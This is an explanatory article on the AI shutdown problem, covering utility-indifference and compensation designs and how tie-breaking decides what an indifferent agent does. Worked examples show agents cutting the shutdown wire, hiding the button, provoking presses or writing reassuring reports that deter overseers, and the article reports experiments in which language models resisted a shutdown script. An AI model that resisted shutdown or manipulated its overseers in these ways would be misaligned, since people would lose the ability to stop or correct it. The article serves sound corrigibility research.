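# Tie-breaking in indifference-based shutdown designs for AI

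## What is the shutdown problem, and what decides when an agent is indifferent?

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that does useful work, shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. An agent here is any program that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) posed the problem as a small version of a larger one, which is how to build "corrigible" agents that tolerate or assist their makers' attempts to correct them or turn them off. The three-part wording follows Thornley (2024), who treats the problem in *The shutdown problem* as an engineering puzzle for decision theorists.

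An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can achieve more of that goal if it keeps running. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". One family of proposed solutions adjusts the agent's goals until it expects exactly the same value whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. Such an agent gains nothing by resisting the button, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order. When two actions are worth exactly the same to an agent, its goals cannot decide between them, so the choice depends on something else, which may be as trivial as the order in which the actions are listed.

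Some evidence of resistance to shutdown already exists, though how much it proves is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by spelling out how the models were to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that such results fall far short of showing that future systems would resist when a catastrophe was at stake,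 since nothing in the experiment involved serious harm. That criticism concerns the urgency of the problem, and leaves open the design question of whether anyone can write down a goal that makes an agent indifferent to its shutdown button being pressed.

### Expected utility and ties

Most work on that question models the agent as a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

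The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

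Now let the chance of rain be exactly 50%. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as taking it. The encyclopedia advises choosing the act with the highest expected utility, "or one of them" if several tie, but the theory doesn't specify which one. The actions that share the highest expected utility form the tied set, and whatever selects one of them is the tie-breaking rule.

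Every working program has a tie-breaking rule, even if its author never thought about one. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the function that finds the position of the largest number in a list returns the first position when several numbers tie for largest. An agent built on that function takes whichever tied action is listed first. A designer could instead have the agent choose at random among the tied actions, or name a default action that wins every tie. Rounding can also break a tie before the rule applies. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out very slightly above 0.3, so two actions whose values are mathematically equal may have different computed values.

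The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, as Sunstein recounts in *Picking vs. Choosing*, distinguished choosing, where differences in preference determine the act, from picking, where the preferences are symmetrical. Shoppers constantly pick between identical tins, which does no harm because nobody else minds which tin they take. With a shutdown button, however, the people overseeing the agent may care enormously about a choice to which the agent is indifferent.

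### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

An observer who sees only an agent's actions can easily mistake a tie-break for a preference. Suppose an agent leaves its shutdown button alone a thousand times in a row. It may prefer to do so, or it may be indifferent and have a rule that selects the same action every time. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, calls the second case indifferent selection. Economists have often ruled it out by assuming that an indifferent agent would visibly randomise. Danan finds that assumption hard to justify, because nothing stops an indifferent agent from always choosing the same option.

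The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a better test in 1954, and Danan makes it precise. The test adds a small bonus to the option the agent has been passing over. If the agent was indifferent, any bonus will switch its choice, whereas if it had a real preference, a small enough bonus will not. Danan proves that observed choices uniquely determine the agent's preferences under fairly mild conditions: the agent always takes what it strictly prefers, its tastes are continuous, and near every option lies a slightly better one. An agent that leaves its button alone only because of a tie-break would therefore disable it for any bonus, however small.

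Philosophers call a small improvement to an option a sweetening, and they use it to separate two ways of lacking a preference. If two envelopes each hold three dollar bills, most people do not care which they get, but they want the one that gains a fourth bill. They were indifferent between the original envelopes. Someone torn between job offers in two cities, however, may well stay just as torn if one employer adds a hundred dollars to the salary. A lack of preference that survives a sweetening in this way is called a preferential gap. In Thornley's formal terms, an agent is indifferent between two options if it finds each at least as good as the other, and has a preferential gap if it finds neither at least as good as the other.

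An agent that maximises a single utility function cannot have preferential gaps. It assigns every option a number, so it prefers the option with the higher number and is indifferent if the numbers are equal. Any design that works by adjusting such a function can therefore produce only indifference, which adding a penny to either option would break. A rival approach, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), trains agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, which leaves gaps between an early shutdown and a late one. Tie-breaking can still cause harm when there are gaps. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that an agent which always picks at random between options it cannot compare can lose money through a chain of trades. It might swap the job with the extra hundred dollars for the other job, then swap back to the first job without the hundred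 dollars. The agent can avoid this loss by deliberately sticking to one of the options.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues use a three-step model. First the agent takes an action. Then the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent plans backwards, working out the best second action for each observation and then choosing the first action with the highest expected utility given those later responses. The chance of a press depends on the first action, so the agent can persuade its programmers not to press the button or provoke them into pressing it.

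The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at stating what they want, and they do not fully trust it, which is why they want a button at all. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function U that meets five conditions:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
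2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents (programs or machines of its own making) and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) partly explains why, by proving that no single reward signal can satisfy the whole list across a broad class of decision problems if the agent simply maximises the discounted sum of that reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a different construction for the first three conditions and the last, with an extension for subagents.

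### Why simply joining the two goals fails

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to let U equal U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. In the simplest version, U_S gives a fixed reward for shutting down and a lower one for continuing. An agent that sees the button pressed will shut down, as it should, but a problem arises earlier, when the agent chooses its first action.

In the shutdown function alone, the size of the reward for shutting down doesn't matter, because any pair of numbers that gives shutting down the higher value expresses the same preference. But when the two functions are added together, the size of that reward sets the rate at which the agent will trade off being shut down against carrying on.

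Suppose that leaving the overseers alone is worth 10 by U_N if no press follows, and that a press has an even chance of coming. The agent could also deceive the overseers, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either manipulation takes effort and lowers the U_N value to 9. The expected utility of each action then depends on the reward for shutting down:

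| First action | Chance of a press | Value if no press | Reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseers alone | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Deceive them | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Provoke them | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 11.7 |

The agent deceives the overseers when the reward for shutting down is below 7.75, provokes them when it is above 10.25, and leaves them alone only in between. Soares and colleagues prove the general result in two theorems. For any action that gives up some normal utility to make a button press less likely, the agent prefers that action to its default if the reward is low enough. For any action that gives up normal utility to make a press more likely, the agent prefers it if the reward is high enough. Too high a reward can also be dangerous, because an agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach its own button has to get somebody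 else to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that it might deliberately do harm to make that happen.

A designer could aim for the safe range in the middle, but its width depends on how much the agent loses by manipulating. If that loss falls from 1 to 0.1 in the example, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If it falls to zero, only a reward of exactly 10 removes every incentive to manipulate. A capable agent may need only a well-chosen sentence to change an overseer's mind, so a designer cannot count on the loss staying large.

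Soares and colleagues reject explicit penalties for manipulation, because an agent that still stands to gain from influencing its programmers has reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They wanted an agent with no such reason, so they aimed to make a press and no press exactly equal in value to the agent. A fixed reward can't keep the two equal for long, because an agent that wins the lottery, for example, then has more to lose from a press. The design known as utility indifference therefore adds a compensation term that changes with the agent's expectations.

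### No reason to resist, no reason to help

Equality removes the incentive to manipulate by making manipulation no better than leaving the overseers alone. In the example, where the reward is 10 and manipulation doesn't reduce it, leaving the overseers alone, deceiving them and provoking them are each worth exactly 10, so all three belong to the tied set.

Indifference is less than Soares and colleagues asked of a corrigible agent. They wrote that it should "at least tolerate and preferably assist" attempts to turn it off, and that it should tend to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the fault. An agent needs a positive incentive to assist, and indifference doesn't provide one. The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that an agent unsure of its true objective can treat a human's decision to switch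 it off as evidence that carrying on would have been bad by the agent's own standards, so it has something to gain from a working switch. The incentive weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. It also presupposes an agent that is already trying to serve the human's goals, which *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a difficult open problem in itself. Much of the appeal of indifference is that it doesn't require such an agent.

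The two statements of the problem differ slightly. The 2015 conditions require that U not give the agent an incentive to prevent a button press, whereas Thornley's require that the agent not try to prevent one. Thornley gives the agent three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. An agent is shutdown-averse if it would deterministically choose prevention. An indifferent agent has no incentive to prevent a press, but it will choose prevention every time if that action comes first in its list and its code takes the first of several equal maxima. It is then shutdown-averse by Thornley's definition.

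## How does compensation make the agent indifferent, and which actions does it leave tied?

A fixed balance between the normal goal and the shutdown goal is hard to get right. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) found this when he simulated an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car earns 1 at any time. The public presses the button after six time steps unless the agent interferes, but the agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbied for a later press. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars built after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

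A balance set by hand has to be right before the agent starts work. If people leave it open until someone presses the button, the agent has a reason to try to influence it. Holtman credits Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with the way around this problem, which is to have the agent calculate the balance itself. Armstrong first worked out the idea for an AI with a bomb attached. Five years later, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied it to agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate what they are taught.

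### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong wanted an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off, and so had no reason to interfere with them.

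Armstrong's construction requires access to the AI's utility function, u, but the designers don't need to understand what is in it. The direct method would be to give destruction the same utility as a successful betrayal, but the designers would then have to know how much utility the AI gets from betrayal. If they knew that, they could make betrayal worthless to it instead.

The construction relies on a chance event, X, which comes out as either 1 or 0. The designers build X into the detonator, so that the explosives go off if X is 1 and fail if X is 0, and they make 1 very likely. Armstrong then groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X. Each group contains some worlds where X is 1 (call them E₁) and some where it is 0 (E₀). The worlds in E₀ keep their old utility. Each world in E₁ gets a new one:

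v(world) = u(world) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two sets, weighted by probability.

Suppose that after some particular history the AI's utility averages 3 if the explosives go off and 20 if they fail. The formula adds 17 to the utility of every world in which they go off. A world worth 5 is now worth 22, and a world worth 1 is now worth 18, so the AI still ranks these worlds in the same order, but their average is now 20. Without the added 17, a 99% chance of detonation made this history worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 20 = 3.17, and the AI could gain a lot by lowering that chance. With it, the history is worth 20 whatever the chance of detonation.

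To prove that the AI ignores the probability of X, Armstrong also has to account for what the AI learns before X happens. Evidence that ruled out some of the worlds in E₁ but none in E₀ would upset the balance. The AI cannot get such evidence, because the worlds in a group are indistinguishable until X happens, so any evidence that rules out one of them rules out the whole group. The two averages are still equal in every group that remains, so the AI makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that X will be 1.

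Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability stays constant and the AI cannot work out the result in advance. If the AI did discover that X was certain to be 1, the formula would average utility over a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. The constant probability also keeps the averages equal when several groups are pooled, so the AI can begin with rough groups and refine them later, and people with only a crude version of the utility function can still check that the two averages match.

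Since every history now counts for what it would be worth if X were 0, the AI rates each plan by how it would turn out if the explosives failed. The forum thread *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* contains an early argument about the consequences. One participant read the design as making destruction exactly as good as whatever else the AI could achieve. On that reading, a paperclip-making AI that broke ties at random would have an even chance of provoking its own destruction at each decision, and a 99% chance of having done so within seven decisions. The method's author replied that the AI is indifferent only between an attempted detonation that works and one that fails, so it gains nothing by inviting an attempt. If the guard's decision is also unrelated to how well the AI would otherwise do, the AI gains nothing by avoiding an attempt either.

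He conceded, though, that if the AI could remove the explosives without giving anything up, it would be indifferent between removing them and leaving them in place, and its tie-breaking rule would determine which it did. He thought it more realistic that the AI would have to give something up to remove them.

### From a chance event to a button

The agent's first action can sway overseers who are deciding whether to press a button, but it can't sway a quantum measurement. Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, adapted the method to this case in 2015. They compare a press with no press at all. A separate note, *indifference utility functions*, is closer to the detonator example. It considers only cases in which somebody presses the button, and compensates the agent for the difference between a press that fails to change its goals and one that succeeds.

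Their function U combines U_N and U_S as before, but adds a compensation term, f, to U_S. The term has a separate value for each first action, a, and each value must make the two cases equal in expectation.

Let v_N(a) be the normal utility the agent can expect after action a if nobody presses the button, and v_S(a) the shutdown utility it can expect if somebody does. Both figures assume that the agent goes on to choose its best second action. The two cases are equal when v_S(a) + f(a) = v_N(a), which gives:

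f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a)

Adding v_N(a) gives the agent the value it would have achieved without the press, which removes its reason to prevent one. Subtracting v_S(a) cancels any value it expected to gain from being shut down, so it no longer has that reason to cause a press.

If p is the probability of a press after action a, the expected utility of that action is:

E[U; a] = (1 − p) × v_N(a) + p × [v_S(a) + f(a)]

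= (1 − p) × v_N(a) + p × v_N(a)

= v_N(a)

The probability of a press has dropped out of the result, and so has the shutdown utility.

The agent can calculate f, although the definition looks circular. Calculating f requires v_S, which depends on what the agent would do after a press. That choice depends on U, and U contains f. Soares and colleagues point out that the first action is already in the past when the agent chooses its second, so f is by then a fixed number. Adding the same number to every option does not change which option is best, so the agent can work out its response to a press from U_S alone and then calculate f.

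The same observation proves that an agent which sees the button pressed acts exactly as if U_S were its only goal (their Theorem 3), so it shuts down if it still can. Nalisnick stresses in the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* that the agent is indifferent to shutdown only at its first decision, and that by the second it prefers to shut down.

By Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever of any two first actions has the higher v_N. It will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. A compensated agent therefore will not deceive or provoke the overseers if doing so would lower its normal utility at all, whatever the reward for shutting down.

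By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent keeps maximising U_N.

### Acting as if the press will not come

The agent can be indifferent without believing anything false. It may be nearly certain that a press is coming, and be able to predict the minute, but this doesn't affect how it ranks its first actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this effective disbelief and explain it with a coin. A gambler who is sure that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will a gambler who knows the coin might land heads but whose total winnings are fixed at the same sum whenever it does, because the bet changes those winnings only if the coin lands tails. They prove that the two kinds of agent behave identically,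 provided that neither can influence the event.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also extend compensation beyond three steps. The 2015 design needs a bonus and a penalty for every history the agent might have reached in a longer task. Their method instead adds a single compensation term when the agent switches from one reward to another. This term equals what the agent could still have earned under the old reward, minus what it expects to earn under the new one. The agent acts as the old reward requires until the switch, and as the new one requires afterward.

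Their example is a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar to anyone wearing one. It loses a point if it asks a guest for identification, or if a human spot check of 1% of guests finds that it made a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it serves. Judging guests by their looks earns the robot slightly under 0.50 points per guest on average, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, because it serves twice as many drinks. A robot that adds the two rewards together therefore gives everyone a wristband. Compensation at the switch from door to bar cancels what the robot would gain from the extra wristbands, so it judges guests by their looks and still serves the drinks.

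The robot at the door cares about the wristbands only because of a reward it will receive later. Once compensation cancels that reward, the robot has no reason to hand out too many, as its owners wanted. But compensation also cancels good reasons for preparing, and the owners of a shutdown button want an agent to do some things that are worth doing now only because the button may be pressed later.

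### Which actions tie

The expected utility of a first action is just v_N(a), so two first actions tie whenever they have the same v_N, even if they differ in how likely they make a press or in how well a shutdown would work after one. Compensation was meant to make the agent indifferent to whether somebody presses the button, but it also makes the agent indifferent to everything that matters only through the press, including whether the overseers can find the button, how quickly the machinery stops, and whether it stops at all.

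Part of the tie follows from a more general principle. As Thorstad sets out, Thornley assumes that an agent is indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it values equally. From this and five other assumptions, Thornley proves that an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and reliably cause one if it prefers the button pressed. Compensation makes the two outcomes equally good, so the theorem no longer applies. But the assumption still does, so an agent with nothing else at stake is indifferent between preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone.

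An invented example shows what the tied set can contain. An agent controls heavy machinery connected by a wire to a shutdown button. Under U_N, the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button. The overseers have a 50% chance of pressing it if the agent doesn't influence them. There is a 5% chance that the wire is faulty, in which case the machinery keeps running after a press, whatever the agent does then. U_S scores a full shutdown at 0 and a failure to stop at −100, so v_S for leaving the switch alone is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = −5.

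The agent has four other options. It can hide the button, provoke the overseers into pressing it, or cut the wire, none of which lowers the value of its work. It can also test the wire and fix any fault, which takes a moment and lowers that value by 0.01.

| First action | v_N | Chance of a press | v_S | Value without compensation | Compensation f | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
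| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 0.5 | −5 | 2.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Hide the button | 10 | 0.1 | −5 | 8.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Provoke a press | 10 | 0.9 | −5 | −3.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Cut the wire | 10 | 0.5 | −100 | −45 | 110 | 10 |
| Test and mend the wire | 9.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.995 | 9.99 | 9.99 |

Without compensation, the agent hides the button because it expects to do much better if nobody presses it. But it also has a strong reason to keep the wire working, since it rates mending the wire above leaving the switch alone and cutting the wire far below everything else. Compensation removes both the incentive to hide the button and the incentive to maintain the wire. Cutting the wire lowers v_S by 95 and raises f by 95, so the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100 + 110) = 10, the same as leaving the switch alone.

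Mending the wire ranks last, by 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that no improvement in shutdown, however large, can make up for such a loss. Mending the wire, the action the overseers most want, is therefore outside the tied set, so no tie-breaking rule can select it.

The four-way tie assumes, as in the example, that whether the overseers press the button is unrelated to how well the work is going. If they pressed mainly when the work was going badly, hiding the button or provoking a press would change which situations went unpressed, and so change the average that v_N measures. Either action could then be better or worse than leaving the button alone, and the agent would again have a reason to interfere or to refrain. The overseers must also still be able to find the button. If the agent hid it so well that nobody could ever press it, v_S would be an average over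 cases that never occur, and calculating it would involve the same division by zero as for Armstrong's AI.

### Three ways to break the tie

The tied actions can be judged by what the overseers would decide if left alone, which is to press the button in half of all cases. Suppose that hiding the button only prevents some of those presses, and that provoking the overseers only adds to them. Hiding the button can then keep the agent running when the overseers would have wanted it to stop, and provoking them can make it stop when they would have let it run.

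If the agent leaves the switch alone, it keeps running against the overseers' wishes in 2.5% of cases, all because of the faulty wire. Hiding the button raises that figure to 40.5%, because only a tenth of cases now end in a press and the wire sometimes fails even then. Cutting the wire raises it to 50%, every case in which the overseers want a shutdown. Provoking a press keeps it at 2.5% but causes needless shutdowns in 38% of cases.

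An agent that maximises U sees no difference among these results, so they depend on the rule that picks one action from the four:

| Tie-breaking rule | What the agent does | Runs on against the overseers' wishes | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in an alphabetical list | Cuts the wire every time | 50% | 0% |
| Equal chances for all four | Takes each action a quarter of the time | 23.9% | 9.5% |
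| A default of leaving the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone every time | 2.5% | 0% |

All three agents have the same goals, beliefs and compensation term. The first agent might have left the switch alone if its list had been in a different order. If a colleague then sorted that list alphabetically, the agent would start cutting the wire. Its utility function would be unchanged, so examining it would not reveal the cause.

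Choosing at random avoids the worst row of the table on any single occasion, but the risk accumulates. An agent that faced this choice seven times would have about an 87% chance of cutting the wire at least once. One cut may be enough to prevent shutdown if nobody notices and mends it.

The default does best, but it still leaves the overseers with a switch that fails one time in twenty. It also works only because someone anticipated this choice and knew which of the tied actions was harmless.

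Carey (2017) notes the same gap in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. If designers keep a system precisely indifferent, he writes, the action it selects "will often be undefined". He considers having the system defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but finds that it would defer too often. In his setting, shutting down always has exactly the same value as the best alternative, so the system would have to ask for instructions whenever it could shut down, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy. The problem is smaller in the 2015 model, because only first actions with equal v_N tie. How much smaller depends on how often an agent can tamper with its button without lowering v_N.

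A later paper, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), proves that utility indifference, with a large enough penalty for disobedience, produces an agent that people can safely shut down if four conditions hold. Two of these are that every instruction always has some chance of being given and that shutting the agent down never does harm. The other two apply to every tied action, meaning every first action that maximises normal utility on the assumption that no shutdown request comes. After each of these actions, the human must be "vigilant", which means asking for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and the agent must still be able to obey.

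These conditions must hold for every tied action, because the agent's goals don't determine which one it will take. In the wire example, hiding the button violates the vigilance condition, assuming the overseers are right to want a shutdown, and cutting the wire violates the obedience condition. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about that agent, even though leaving the switch alone is one of its best actions.

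## Do small costs settle the tie in the overseer's favour?

The wire example has a four-way tie only because hiding the button, provoking a press and cutting the wire all take no effort. Real interference usually takes some, so a designer might hope that such ties hardly ever arise and that the agent will leave its button alone because anything else takes more effort.

Armstrong relied on small costs to settle the tie when he introduced the detonator. He thought an indifferent AI might still betray its makers, but would most likely do so without first capturing the detonator, because a plan that omits this step is simpler and less likely to fail. Suppose that betrayal is worth 20 to the AI, failure is worth nothing, and capturing the detonator first adds a 1% chance of failure. The longer plan is then worth 19.8. An ordinary AI would accept that loss to avoid destruction, but an indifferent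 AI gains nothing by avoiding it, so it leaves the detonator where the guard can use it.

By Theorem 4, a compensated agent won't accept any loss, however small, to change the chance of a press. This is an advantage over a fixed reward for shutting down, whose safe range shrinks as the loss from manipulation gets smaller. With compensation, a loss of 0.01 for hiding the button reduces that action's value to 9.99 and removes it from the tied set. If provoking a press and cutting the wire also lose 0.01 each, leaving the switch alone is the single best action and no tie-breaking rule is needed.

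Thornley gives a more recent version of the argument. His agents have preferential gaps instead of exact indifference, but they also refuse to give anything up to change when shutdown comes. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of making two later. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2, but Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip against 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 against 2 if it comes late, so the agent allows it. A compensated agent would make the same choice by looking only at the second comparison.

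Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown "almost always" takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could otherwise put directly into what it values.

### When interference pays

This reasoning works for steps that an agent would add to its plan only to interfere with the button, but not for steps that interfere with it and also help with the job.

Suppose the wire contains copper the agent can use, and stripping it out leaves the agent 0.01 better off after accounting for the labour. The table compares this case with two others. In all three, hiding the button leaves the agent 0.01 worse off.

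| Surroundings | Hide the button | Provoke a press | Cut the wire | Leave the switch alone | What the agent does | Runs on against the overseers' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interference costs 0.01 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 10 | Leaves the switch alone | 2.5% |
| Only hiding costs 0.01 | 9.99 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Depends on the tie-breaking rule | 2.5% or 50% |
| Hiding costs 0.01, and the copper is worth 0.01 | 9.99 | 10 | 10.01 | 10 | Cuts the wire every time | 50% |

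In the second case, an agent that takes the first action in an alphabetical list still cuts the wire, so making one kind of interference costly does not help. An agent that picks at random does only somewhat better than before. It keeps running against the overseers' wishes in 18.3% of cases, down from 23.9%, but it stops needlessly in 12.7%, up from 9.5%, because it now causes the button to be pressed more often.

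Even the best of the earlier tie-breaking rules, leaving the switch alone by default, fails in the third case because there is no tie. A harsher shutdown utility would not help either, because the compensation term would rise to cancel it.

Holtman found the same reversal in his simulated car factory. He let the compensated agent press or disable its button at the third time step, and varied how this interference affected the number of cars made during that step. When interfering reduced the step's output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When interfering raised output by 1%, the agent always interfered, and pressing and disabling were equally good. When interfering didn't change output, pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone were all equally good. After disabling the button, the agent kept making petrol cars until the simulation ended.

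### Carey's way round the button

Carey's examples, which circulated in 2017 and were published in 2018, show how much a small gain of this kind could harm the people in charge. In a simplified version, a robot can do a safe job, worth 1 to its owner, or a risky one, which is worth 2 half the time and loses 50 the other half. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code makes the loss look like a large gain. A robot with that error takes the risky job whatever its owner says. The disaster happens in only 5% of cases, but the owner loses 2.5 on average from it, which is more than the 2 the owner can make at best.

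A shutdown command protects the owner if the robot's code forces it to obey and the risky job always includes a point where the owner can give the command. The owner asks for the safe job and orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. That strategy earns 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

Carey then adds a route to the risky job that avoids this point. To discourage the robot from taking it, he tries what he calls a very naive form of utility indifference, in which a robot that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected to earn from then on. A robot that reaches the point gains nothing by disobeying, but it may still gain by avoiding the point altogether. If the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off than the ordinary route, it stays on the ordinary route and the owner keeps the 0.9. If the detour leaves it slightly better off,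 the robot takes it, and no strategy gives the owner a positive return. Carey, who calls the arrangement "brittle", considers the second case just as realistic, since the robot might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

The 2015 compensation term wouldn't prevent this. If the detour is a first action with a higher v_N, then by Theorem 4 the agent must take it.

### Larger gains

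Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) attributes the problem to the difference between a signal and the object that carries it. In one of its designs, people correct an agent's goals through an input terminal, and the agent is indifferent to what the terminal will transmit. But the terminal is made of useful matter, so a paperclip-making agent may take it apart for spare parts or melt it down for paperclips.

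An agent would gain little from spare parts, but it could gain much more from control over people. The same work considers an agent that plans as though its stop button had no effect. Such an agent might calculate that people would make paperclips for it under threat, and would give in more readily if it first blocked their access to the button. It would then have a strong reason to block the button, even though it ignores the button's effect. The incentive disappears only if the overseers would always reach the button first.

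An agent may also favour interference that uses up resources and yields none. In a variation on Thornley's example, the agent treats successful resistance as a sign of its own power, and therefore expects 10 paperclips in the second step if it resists and survives. It still expects more paperclips from allowing shutdown if the end comes early (1 versus 0), but now expects more from resisting if the end comes late (10 versus 3). Thornley's principle does not favour either option here. A compensated agent would resist, because it considers only the case without a shutdown.

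Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice. Surviving without resisting would also be good news for the agent, since it would suggest that people mean to let it keep running. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent would choose a feeble attempt that hardly changes its chances of survival. As the agent learned how powerful it was, this evidence would count for less, but resisting would still use up resources.

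### Making interference expensive

Designers have some control over these costs and gains. Holtman thinks they can usually make tampering a net loss without much difficulty. In one of his designs, the agent may pursue its normal goal only while a remote centre keeps sending signed permission messages, and people press the "button" by stopping the messages. To get around this, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and either should take far more effort than cutting a wire. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* recommends placing the input terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap metal nearer the factory. Thornley suggests that people could pledge to stop trading with agents they catch resisting, and could also train agents to dislike resisting. Even a weak, inconsistent dislike would count as a cost.

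Such measures should work better on an indifferent agent than on an ordinary one, which stands to gain from avoiding shutdown and so will look for ways around a penalty. If an indifferent agent would cut the shutdown wire only for its copper, making copper easier to get elsewhere removes its reason to cut the wire.

However, designers first have to foresee that the copper could be useful to the agent, and if they could not fully capture what they wanted in U_N, they may be no better at predicting what an agent pursuing it will find useful. This can also change after they install the switch, if a shortage makes some component valuable. Holtman adds that a clever attacker might deliberately create conditions in which the agent gains by disabling the button.

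### Side effects on the overseers' decision

An agent can interfere with shutdown without treating interference as either a cost or a benefit. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. It puts all its resources into paperclips and none into resisting shutdown, and moving the factory would mean fewer paperclips. Thornley regards the interference as accidental and recommends several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

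Spare buttons guard well against a badly placed factory, but they do little against anything that affects the people who decide whether to press them, because one change of mind can leave every button unused.

Suppose the agent in the wire example writes a weekly report. It has found that confident, reassuring reports get its requests for supplies approved sooner, which raises the value of its work from 10 to 10.05. These reports also worry the overseers less, which lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 30%. If the reports prevent some presses and cause none, then in 21.5% of cases the agent now keeps running when, without the reports, the overseers would have wanted it to stop. The agent wrote the reports to get supplies, and its goals give it no reason to seek or avoid their effect on the overseers.

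Forbidding everything that makes a press less likely would be too broad. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent obey shutdown commands, which helps convince its programmers that it is safe. An honest report of good work may reassure people as much as a slanted one, and they would be right to feel reassured.

It can be hard to tell which kind of influence an agent has used. A participant in the forum thread *What's hard about the shutdown problem* imagines a money-making AI that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to people who run such AIs. The AI may be earning money for its owner legitimately, or it may be bribing the owner not to press the button. With good enough tools, the participant would look inside the AI to see whether it had counted the lower chance of a press as a reason for the plan. If the agent were properly compensated,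 this inspection would always find that it had not, even though the stipend would still give the owner a new reason to keep it running.

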